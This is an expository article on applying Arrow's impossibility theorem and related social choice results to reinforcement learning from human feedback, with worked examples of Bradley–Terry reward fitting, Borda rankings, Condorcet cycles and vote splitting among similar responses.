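# Arrow's theorem and related impossibility results for aggregating human feedback

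## How many raters' judgments become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's opinions of its responses. People compare responses, a second model is trained to predict which response people will prefer, and the first model is then trained to write responses that the second one scores highly. Social choice theory, a much older subject, is the mathematical study of how a group whose members want different things can reach one collective decision. Its best-known result is an impossibility theorem published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can have all of a short list of desirable properties. Social choice theory is relevant to RLHF because the people who judge a model's responses often disagree, but RLHF still gives each response a single score.

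RLHF is now only one part of how developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as coming after a stage in which the model imitates example answers, and alongside a newer kind of training in which a program checks whether mathematics or code is right. Human judgment is left to cover what no program can check, such as tone or how much to explain, and people can disagree about these things simply because their tastes differ.

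### One prompt through the pipeline

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real dataset. The prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other treats the choice as a matter of personal preference in 53. A developer can get such a pair by running the prompt through two models, or twice through the same model, because a language model picks its words partly at random.

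Then people read the responses and choose which they prefer. The classic published account of this stage is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained before ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Companies still pay people to do this. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of responses. AI models now supply some of the judgments.

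Suppose ten raters judge the necklace pair and seven choose the short response. The developer pools their verdicts with everyone else's. Each record holds the prompt, the winning response and the losing one. The standard fit doesn't use the rater's identity, and it usually doesn't use how strongly the rater felt. Lambert notes that even when the interface offers a graded scale, developers commonly keep only which response the rater preferred.

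Next the developer fits the reward model. This is typically a language model with an altered final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to the verdicts:

P(a rater prefers response a to response b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the short response has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose the short one. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference enters the formula. Training starts from the recorded verdicts and adjusts the rewards to make those verdicts as probable as possible under the model. For the necklace pair alone, the best fit makes the probability equal to the observed 0.7, which requires a reward difference of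 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. This step can make a response with a modestly higher reward almost the only one the model gives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the result of ideal training: a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the model began by writing the two necklace responses equally often. With β at 1, the odds become 7 to 3 in favor of the short one, the same as among the raters. With β at 5, they become about 69 to 1, and the model would hardly ever write the long response that three raters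 preferred.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization, solves the same optimisation problem more simply, so the same questions about combining raters' judgments apply.

### When the fit is a vote

A seven-to-three split could arise because all ten raters lean the same way and each errs three times in ten. It could also arise because seven raters consistently prefer short answers and three consistently prefer long ones. Both cases produce the same records and the same fitted reward. If the raters share a leaning, 0.85 estimates it, and more data will make the estimate more precise. If their tastes differ, there is no common leaning to estimate, and 0.85 is the result of a vote under a rule that nobody chose as a voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing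 with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that because RLHF assumes people's choices reflect one true reward up to noise, it becomes an opaque way of aggregating judgments when raters are diverse.

Some of the disagreement is certainly noise. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes OpenAI projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom lost the work for using AI to do it. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response.

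Noise does not seem to explain most of the disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual ratings in two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Leaving out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, they found raters divided on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. They judged that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and that errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. The proportions for each cause are only rough, because they rest on the researchers' guesses about why raters chose as they did, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6).

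*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 paper, argues that raters sometimes have no underlying preference and answer because the task requires it. Such answers may be neither mistakes nor expressions of preference. Pooling them is not collective choice in any useful sense, because there are no preferences to combine.

The usual ways of collecting data make disagreement among raters hard to see. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money they sent most comparisons to only one rater, so for most pairs the dataset doesn't show whether a second rater would have disagreed. Where several raters do judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's verdict, so a seven-to-three split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way scored the preferred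 response higher by about as much on divided pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed, and that training on every individual verdict did not fix the problem.

### Preference profiles and a cycle

To treat the fit as a vote, we assume that each rater can rank all the responses to a prompt from best to worst. The list of all the raters' rankings is called a preference profile. An aggregation rule turns any profile into one collective result, which may be a complete ranking or a single chosen response. Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce rankings, but a similar theorem holds for rules that choose a single response. RLHF involves both kinds of result, since the reward model ranks every response it scores, while the person who asked about the necklace normally gets one answer.

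Add a third response to the necklace prompt, one that just recommends silver, and take three raters.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | short | long | silver |
| Rater 2 | long | silver | short |
| Rater 3 | silver | short | long |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer short to long, raters 1 and 2 prefer long to silver, and raters 2 and 3 prefer silver to short. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, although each rater's own ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it.

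No assignment of one number per response can match these majorities. The reward for short would have to exceed the reward for long, which would have to exceed the reward for silver, which would have to exceed the reward for short. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one majority corresponds to a reward difference of ln 2, about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would therefore add up to about 2.08, but differences around a cycle always add up to zero. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one.

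The tie also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. Suppose raters compare short with long twice as often as either other pair, and every pair still splits two to one. The best fit is then about 0.13 for short, 0 for silver and −0.13 for long. Silver now outranks long, though two of the three raters prefer long to silver. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, published in 2026, makes the general point that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function.

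When majority preferences form a cycle, a different aggregation rule can still produce a ranking, but the result depends on the rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three rules each put a different option first. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, produces the ranking C, B, A. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, produces A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority, produces B, C, A. The example doesn't show that cycles are common among real raters, since that depends on how similar the raters are and how many responses they judge.

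### How feedback differs from an election

In a textbook election, every voter ranks every candidate on a short, fixed list. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how human feedback differs. The candidates are pieces of text, and there is practically no limit to their number. Each rater sees a small sample of them, few raters see any given one, and nothing guarantees who will judge what. So nobody ever observes the full preference profile. Completing the table above takes nine pairwise judgments, three from each rater. A dataset that sends each pair to one rater contains only three of the nine, and whether those three form a cycle depends on which rater happened to get which pair.

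RLHF has to produce a function that can score text nobody has judged, whereas an election only has to pick a winner from the existing candidates. Halpern and colleagues list three ways the reward model must generalise: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the raters to the wider population of users. Ouyang and colleagues ran a small test of the third. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose judgments were in the training data. The drop is small, but the raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through the same two companies, so the test is weak evidence about other people.

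A candidate can also be defined in more than one way. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so it is natural to treat each prompt as a separate election. Dai and Fleisig instead treat every prompt-response pair as a candidate in a single election, because the reward model has to score them all. This choice matters when applying theorems about voting to reward models. A voting rule can place each candidate wherever the ballots put it, but a reward model uses the same weights to produce every score, so raters' judgments of responses about necklaces can change the score of a response about income tax that no rater has read.

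## Arrow's theorem applied to a reward model trained on pooled comparisons

Arrow's theorem concerns an easier problem than the one developers face. It assumes a single prompt, a fixed list of responses, and a complete ranking from every rater. Because the impossibility holds even with this complete information, developers can't remove it by collecting more comparisons.

### The five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the theorem in its now standard form. Take a finite number of raters and at least three responses. Each rater ranks all the responses and may rank some of them equal. The theorem concerns aggregation rules that meet five conditions:

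- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile. Three raters can each rank three responses in 13 ways, counting ties, so there are already 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- Transitive ranking: the result is always a ranking of all the responses, perhaps with ties. If a is at least level with b, and b with c, then a is at least level with c.
- Unanimity: if every rater prefers a to b, the result puts a above b.
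- Arrow's independence: the collective order of a and b depends only on how each rater ranks a against b. If every rater's opinion on that pair is the same in two profiles, the collective order of the pair must be the same too.
- No dictatorship: there is no single rater whose strict preferences the result always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. His first version, from 1950, used slightly different ones. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that unanimity replaced two older requirements only in the second edition of Arrow's book.

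Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except transitive ranking, which it fails whenever the majorities form a cycle, as they did among the three necklace responses.

### The proof

A group of raters is decisive for a over b if the rule ranks a above b whenever everyone in the group prefers a to b, whatever the other raters prefer. By unanimity, the group of all raters is decisive for every pair. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until only one rater is left.

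The first step shows that a group that can determine the ranking of one pair against everyone else's opposition can determine the ranking of every pair. Suppose the rule puts a above b when everyone in group G prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a. Take a third response, c, and any profile in which everyone in G prefers a to c. The other raters may rank a and c either way. Now change only the position of b, so that members of G put it between a and c and everyone else puts it above both. Universal domain guarantees that the rule still gives a result. The rule puts a above b, because G prefers a and everyone else prefers b, and it puts b above c by unanimity. By transitivity, it puts a above c. Nobody's ranking of a against c has changed, so by independence the rule must also have put a above c in the original profile. G is therefore decisive for a over c. A similar argument, moving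 a instead of b, makes G decisive for c over b. Repeating these two moves with other responses covers every pair.

The second step shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one. Split such a group, G, into two parts, G1 and G2, and reuse the rankings from the necklace example:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in G1 | short | long | silver |
| Everyone in G2 | silver | short | long |
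| Everyone else | long | silver | short |

Everyone in G prefers short to long, so the rule puts short above long. If the rule also puts short above silver, then G1 has prevailed against everyone else, because only G1 prefers short to silver. Otherwise, silver is at least level with short and therefore above long. G2 has then prevailed against everyone else, because only G2 prefers silver to long. By independence, whichever of G1 and G2 prevailed will do so on that pair in every profile where the opinions on the pair are the same. By the first step, that group is then decisive for every pair.

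Because the number of raters is finite, repeatedly splitting a decisive group ends with a single decisive rater, who is a dictator. The argument depends on the cycle because a rule that must produce a ranking has to overrule one of the cycle's majorities, and independence then makes the minority that prevailed there decisive in general.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit ranks by

Now suppose a developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to one prompt. Every rater judges every pair, and each response has a score of its own that can take any value. Write p(a, b) for the share of raters who prefer a to b, and q(a, b) for the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from their rewards. The fit chooses the rewards that minimise

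−Σ p(a, b) ln q(a, b), summed over all ordered pairs.

Raising r(a) slightly changes this sum at a rate of Σ [q(a, b) − p(a, b)], summed over the other responses b. At the best fit that rate is zero, so for every response a

Σ q(a, b) = Σ p(a, b).

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of other responses gives the Borda score of a, which is the share of raters who prefer a to another response, averaged over all the other responses. So the fitted model's predicted shares for each response have the same average as the actual shares, but the predicted share for any particular pair can differ from the actual one.

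The response with the higher Borda score also gets the higher reward. Adding one half to the left-hand side, for the comparison of a with itself, makes it the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r(b)))) over all responses b, with t set to r(a). This function of t is the same for every response and always rises with t, so rewards and Borda scores put the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

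*Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford's online textbook on learning from human preferences, makes the same connection for Direct Preference Optimization but warns that it can fail if some kinds of response appear in the comparisons too often, if different groups of raters judge different pairs, or if preferences are intransitive. The first two warnings are sound, but the third doesn't apply to a fit with free scores, because the derivation above doesn't assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the necklace cycle, every response has a Borda score of one half, so the fit could not separate them.

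This fit meets four of Arrow's conditions. Rewards are numbers, so they always form a transitive ranking. The fit uses only the number of raters on each side of each comparison, so it treats raters alike and has no dictator. It handles every profile, with one repair: if all the raters put the same response first, the best reward for that response is infinite, and the developer has to add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the order. It also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third response prefers a to it as well, so a does at least as well as b against every other response and wins their direct comparison outright. (Reward models that use the same weights for many responses can fail this condition.)

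By Arrow's theorem, the fit must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that this happens because the fitted order of two responses depends on the other comparisons in the dataset.

### Two profiles with the same opinions of B and R

Suppose a user asks what color to paint a front door, and three responses recommend blue (B), red (R) and green (G). A hundred raters rank the responses from best to worst.

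| | 55 raters | 45 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | B, R, G | R, G, B |
| Profile 2 | B, G, R | R, B, G |

In both profiles, the same 55 raters prefer B to R and the same 45 prefer R to B. The profiles differ only in where raters rank G.

In profile 1, 45% of raters prefer R to B and all raters prefer R to G, so R's Borda score is 0.725. B is preferred to each of the others by 55% of raters, so its score is 0.55. In profile 2, 55% of raters prefer B to R and all raters prefer B to G, so B's score is 0.775. R is preferred to each of the others by 45% of raters, so its score is 0.45. The reward model therefore ranks R first in profile 1 and B first in profile 2.

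With G's reward set at zero, the best fit for profile 1 gives R a reward of about 1.52 and B about 0.99. These rewards predict that 63% of raters would choose R over B, but 45% do. For profile 2, the best fit gives B about 1.52 and R about 0.53, which predicts that 73% would choose B over R, but 55% do. Reinforcement learning then widens the gap. If the language model initially writes B and R equally often, ideal training with β at 5 makes R about 14 times as likely as B in profile 1, and B about 142 times as likely as R in profile 2.

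### Is independence worth having?

The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, gives an example in which the candidate with the most first places wins. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place and changed nothing else, Kasich would win. Under a rule that satisfies independence, that move could not change the order of Trump and Kasich. In RLHF, Rubio corresponds to whatever other responses the language model happened to write for the prompt, and those seem a poor reason to rank R above B.

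Arrow's own arguments for the condition were weaker. One was that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that here an option disappears while opinions stay the same, whereas the condition is about opinions changing while the options stay the same. (Luce's choice axiom differs from both, since it is about the odds of choosing one option over another as the menu changes.) Arrow also argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. But a developer can observe what raters think of G as easily as what they think of B and R. The encyclopedia reports a similar objection from Gerry Mackie, that Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, so voters' opinions of him were observable and, in the ordinary sense,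 relevant.

Maskin's main objection to independence is that it forces a rule to ignore people's opinions of a third option, which are evidence of how strongly they feel about the other two. Profile 1 is one of his examples. The 45 raters who prefer R to B rank G between them, while the 55 who prefer B to R rank those two next to each other. Having a response in between suggests a wider gap. If each rater's liking for each response were a random number between 0 and 1, the gap would average 1/2 with another response in between and 1/4 without. The 45 would then gain 22.5 in total from getting R instead of B, and the 55 would lose 13.75. In profile 2, the 55 rank G in between, and the same calculation favors B.

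A weaker independence condition would let the rule use the number of responses a rater ranks between two others. In the textbook chapter's version, a change in the raters' rankings can't switch the winner from one response to another if every rater keeps the two in the same order with the same number of responses between them. The Borda count meets this condition because each rater changes the difference between the two responses' totals by one point, plus one more for each response ranked between them. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets a modified independence condition of this kind, a weak consistency requirement, and the conditions that single out majority rule when there are two options, such as equal treatment of voters and of options.

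I have reservations about applying this defence of Borda to RLHF. Maskin assumes that, before anyone knows what the options are, each is as likely as any other to be liked or disliked. Responses from a language model may not meet this assumption. If the model writes ten versions of one answer, they can all rank between two other answers and make an ordinary preference between those two look intense.

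Reward learning has its own reason to drop independence, though, because it must order responses that no rater has compared. If raters have compared a with b and b with c, the fit can use those results to order a and c. A method that used only direct judgments would have no data for most pairs. But without independence, a rater who wants B to beat R can help B by pretending to prefer G to R. The encyclopedia reports that Iain McLean defends independence by arguing that voting rules without it are easy to manipulate.

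### What other pipelines give up

Other ways of training on many people's judgments violate different conditions and give different results on the two profiles. The results in the table are for ideal training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Pipeline | Condition given up | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit to all verdicts | independence | R | B |
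| Bradley–Terry fit to majority verdicts | independence | B | B |
| Nash learning from human feedback | transitive ranking | B | B |
| One rater's judgments only | no dictatorship | that rater's favorite | that rater's favorite |
| Fit that assumes one shared reward | universal domain | assumed not to occur | assumed not to occur |
| Several reward models, one drawn at random | single ranking | B 55%, R 45% | B 55%, R 45% |

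Halpern and colleagues point out that if developers keep only the majority's preference on each pair, the fitted reward model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. B wins both of its contests in both profiles, so it ranks first in both. The Copeland rule still violates independence, but on other profiles. In the necklace cycle, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. If rater 2 moves short above silver, short wins two contests and ranks above long, though no rater has changed how they rank short against long.

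Developers can also aim for other rules. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs loss functions whose ideal solutions match the Copeland rule or the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgments. Both rules produce transitive rankings and treat raters alike, so they can't meet independence either.

Nash learning from human feedback gives up the transitive ranking. The developer trains a model to predict what share of raters prefers one response to another, rather than to score each response separately, and these shares can form a cycle. The language model then learns to write responses that raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, as with B in both profiles, the ideal model always writes that response. In the necklace cycle, it writes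 each response a third of the time.

Giving up only part of transitivity doesn't work well. The encyclopedia describes a 1969 result by Allan Gibbard about rules whose strict preferences must be transitive but whose ties need not be. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, some group of raters gets its way whenever its members all agree, and each member can block any strict ranking they oppose. If the rule also treats raters alike, that group must include everyone, so a 99-to-1 majority can't get its preferred response ranked higher.

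Weighting raters unequally avoids the theorem only if one rater decides everything. A developer who gives experts double weight gets a ranking by weighted Borda score, which still violates independence. Mishra (2023) reports in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that when OpenAI trained GPT-4, it restricted its raters to people who agreed with its researchers. Such screening gives the excluded people no weight, but the theorem still applies to the raters who remain. Screening can make some patterns of disagreement less likely, which amounts to restricting the domain.

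The Bradley–Terry model assumes a restricted domain, in which raters' choices come from one shared reward plus noise. Within this domain, the fit recovers that reward, and a majority prefers whichever of two responses has the higher reward. The order of any two responses then depends only on how raters split between them, so independence holds. Profiles 1 and 2 lie outside this domain because, under the model, no finite difference in reward produces the unanimous preference for R over G in profile 1 or for B over G in profile 2.

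The remaining option is to stop looking for a single ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of weighted reward models so that, for each pair of responses, the share of models preferring one matches the share of raters who prefer it. For profile 1, two models would be enough, one ranking B, R, G with a weight of 0.55 and the other ranking R, G, B with a weight of 0.45. Drawing one model at random by weight for each answer gives B 55% of the time and R 45%, and the same method gives the same result in profile 2. A developer could also fit a reward model to each user, but the aggregation problem returns when different people have to share one response. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that learns personal reward models and then applies an openly chosen voting rule to them. The developer still has to decide which properties of a voting rule matter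 most, such as resistance to strategic voting or always choosing the response that beats every other by a majority, if one exists.

### Mishra's argument from Arrow

Mishra's paper was an early attempt to apply Arrow's theorem to RLHF. It correctly reports that a rule producing a transitive ranking and satisfying unanimity and independence must be a dictatorship, though it omits universal domain from its list of axioms. It concludes that there is "no unique voting rule" for training a model while treating every rater equally.

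Arrow's theorem doesn't support this conclusion. No rule meets all five conditions, but if independence is dropped, many rules that treat raters equally are available, including Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and instant runoff. These rules can disagree, but showing this doesn't require an impossibility theorem. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, three rules put three different options first. Arrow's theorem also doesn't prevent a longer list of conditions from singling out one rule, as Maskin's list singles out the Borda count, though people can still disagree about which conditions belong on the list.

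Mishra's illustration also contains a mistake. It has three responses, σ1, σ2 and σ3, and these rankings:

| 30% of raters | 45% of raters | 25% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| σ1 | σ2 | σ3 |
| σ2 | σ3 | σ1 |
| σ3 | σ1 | σ2 |

Plurality rule selects σ2, which has the most first places (45%). Majority rule selects nothing, because the preferences form a Condorcet cycle: 55% prefer σ1 to σ2, 75% prefer σ2 to σ3, and 70% prefer σ3 to σ1. Mishra instead reports σ1 for plurality rule and σ2 for majority rule, and may have had instant runoff in mind and swapped the two results. Instant runoff eliminates σ3 and transfers its 25% to σ1, which then wins by 55% to 45%. Read that way, the example still shows that two reasonable rules can disagree. A Bradley–Terry fit would agree with plurality here. The Borda scores are 0.6 for σ2, 0.475 for σ3 and 0.425 for σ1, so the instant-runoff winner would get the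 lowest reward.

Mishra's main practical proposal is that developers publish the voting rule they use, so that auditors can compare models. This is reasonable, and it relies only on the choice of rule being able to change the result, not on Arrow's theorem. Mishra's broader claim, that no model can be aligned with everyone, relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen.

### When raters and prompts are only sampled

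So far every rater has judged every response. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies the case where the developer sees only a sample. The population and the set of prompts are both large, and each prompt has the same number of possible responses. Each data point is one random person's ranking of the responses to one random prompt. The developer's method must use these data points to produce a collective ranking for every prompt. The data points don't identify who gave them, so every method treats people alike, and Qiu proves that no group smaller than half the population can dictate the result.

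With two responses per prompt, sampling causes no serious problem. The method can choose, from the combinations of rankings the model can represent, the one that agrees with the most data points. With enough data, that combination will agree with the whole population at close to the best possible rate. The data needed grows roughly in proportion to the model's flexibility, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data. Qiu proves a similar guarantee for methods that score candidate rankings when there are three or more responses and finitely many prompts.

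But with three or more responses, Arrow's impossibility result applies again. Qiu restates unanimity and independence to hold with probability approaching one as the sample grows, and adds a convergence condition: as data accumulates, the method must converge to one order for any two responses unless the population is evenly split on them. If every combination of rankings is possible, no method meets all three conditions. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, in each of which everyone has the same ranking. No pair can then be tied, so with unlimited data the method converges to a definite ranking, and each block acts as one voter in Arrow's original problem.

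A Bradley–Terry fit violates the convergence condition as well as independence. If the population splits into equal thirds with the three necklace rankings, two thirds prefer short to long, but short and long have the same Borda score. Chance therefore decides which gets the higher reward in any finite sample, however large.

Qiu's stronger theorem applies even though a trained model can't represent every combination of rankings. Qiu calls the order "a above b" privileged if, whenever the model can rank b above a, it can also rank a above b with everything else unchanged. Each privileged order can be drawn as an arrow from a to b. If, for some prompt, these arrows form a loop through three or more responses, then no method meets suitably adapted versions of the three conditions. Such a loop means that the model can put those responses in any order without changing anything else, which is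 enough freedom for Arrow's proof to work.

The argument follows the two steps of the earlier proof but ends sooner. Suppose two thirds of the population prefer a to b and one third prefer b to a. Whichever side prevails is decisive. If the third is decisive, we have a contradiction, because another third could hold the opposite view and would have the same power. If the two thirds are decisive, we can split them into groups of two ninths and four ninths of the population, one of which must be decisive. Both groups are smaller than half the population, so the same contradiction follows.

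Qiu also shows that the conditions can sometimes all hold when there is no loop, but constructs only one example for each pattern of arrows. In these examples, most of the ranking is fixed regardless of people's preferences, and majority votes decide only the order within certain pairs of neighbouring responses. It is unclear how often real language models contain the loops that the theorem needs. A model's outputs share weights, so training that swaps the order of two responses to one prompt will usually change something elsewhere. Qiu illustrates privileged orders but does not measure them.

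## The four-response experiment: two meanings of independence

A Bradley–Terry reward model violates Arrow's independence, because raters' opinions of a third response can reverse the order of two others. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) make what looks like the opposite criticism, arguing that RLHF can go wrong because reward models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), while people's choices between texts don't satisfy it. Both criticisms are right, because "independence of irrelevant alternatives" refers to more than one condition.

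### One question with two or four answers

Xu and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. Their only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer with a short no, while GPT-4 tended to add background, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. The researchers made two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query in the first set had one answer from each model, while every query in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

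GPT-4 also served as the raters. For each query, it was instructed to look for either an informative answer (with probability 0.7) or a concise one (with probability 0.3), and then picked its favorite. With both formats, it chose an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time.

The researchers then trained reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The one trained on pairs matched the simulated rater's choice about 70% of the time. No reward model could do much better, since a fixed score can't predict which instruction the rater received. The one trained on lists of four matched the rater's choice less than half the time, because it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

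An experiment with one prompt and simulated raters can't show how often the reversal happens in practice, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts. But the reversal follows from arithmetic that applies to human raters too.

### How similar answers split the vote

To train on lists, developers need a formula for the chance that a rater picks a particular response from a list S. The standard one extends the Bradley–Terry model:

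P(a rater picks a from S) = e^(r(a)) / Σ e^(r(b)), summed over all responses b in S

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Xu and colleagues explain the failure with a smaller example. Suppose 60% of raters like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and every list contains two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority's raters like their two answers equally, so they split evenly between them. The three answers then get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 of the choices. The best fit reproduces these shares, so it gives the minority's answer a reward ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each of the majority's answers. If each query had offered one answer of each kind, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's answer would have had the higher reward, by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

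The same calculation fits the Oppenheimer experiment. Three similar answers by GPT-4 shared 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, while the single answer by GPT-3.5 got 30%. With three answers against one, each of the three gets a larger share than the single answer only if more than 75% of raters prefer the group of three. If 80% of the simulated raters had favored GPT-4's answers, the lists of four would have given the right order.

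Fitting to favorites from one fixed list ranks responses by how often each is ranked first, which is plurality rule. Fitting to all pairs ranks them by Borda score. A well-known flaw of plurality rule is that similar candidates can split their supporters' votes.

Real lists vary, because a language model writes them partly at random. Xu and colleagues cover this case with a theorem. Suppose the language model writes the majority's kind of answer with probability z, and each list has n answers. Training on favorites then gives the minority's kind the higher reward if the majority's share of raters is below

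F = (z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ)

F is the average share of the majority's kind of answer in lists that contain both kinds. If both kinds had equal rewards, the formula would predict that raters choose the majority's kind a fraction F of the time. When raters choose it less often, its fitted reward must be lower than the other kind's.

For pairs, F is always one half, so any majority is enough. With z at 0.8, a majority needs about 66% of raters when lists have four answers, and close to 80% when lists are very long. A language model that already writes mostly what the majority likes therefore makes the failure more likely. The theorem covers both RLHF with a separate reward model and Direct Preference Optimization. With enough data, either method produces a model that writes almost only the minority's kind of answer.

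Two other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a model write each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, uses the log of the model's own probability for a response as the reward. Suppose there are 10 equally good wordings of the majority's answer and 100 of the minority's. Raters choose a majority wording over a minority one by 60 to 40, so training makes each majority wording 1.5 times as likely as each minority wording. The model then gives the majority's answer only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, because they can be worded in more ways. They prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, a related method.

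### Luce's choice axiom

The list formula rests on Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to be the same on every menu that contains both. The formula satisfies it because the ratio for a and b is e^(r(a) − r(b)), which doesn't depend on the other options.

Xu and colleagues show what is wrong with the axiom using three guesses at someone's favorite pet: dog, cat and feline. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered only dog and cat, they choose each half the time. Adding feline gives cat lovers two ways to say the same thing, so the shares should become 1/2 for dog and 1/4 each for cat and feline. The ratio of dog to cat then rises from 1 to 2, which the axiom forbids. With equal rewards, the formula gives each word a third, so dog's share falls even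 though nobody's preference between dogs and cats has changed.

This objection is almost as old as the axiom. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) trace it to the economist Gerard Debreu, who illustrated it in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers replaced the recordings with a red bus and a blue bus.

### Three conditions with one name

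Besides Arrow's condition and Luce's, people often use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a third idea, that adding or removing an option shouldn't change the collective order of the others.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | raters' opinions of other responses | the collective order of two responses |
| Stability when options come or go | which responses are on the list | the collective order of two responses |
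| Luce's choice axiom | which responses are on the list | the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two responses |

The first two are requirements on a rule for combining preferences. Luce's axiom is a claim about the choices made by one rater, by a random member of a population, or by a model that predicts such choices.

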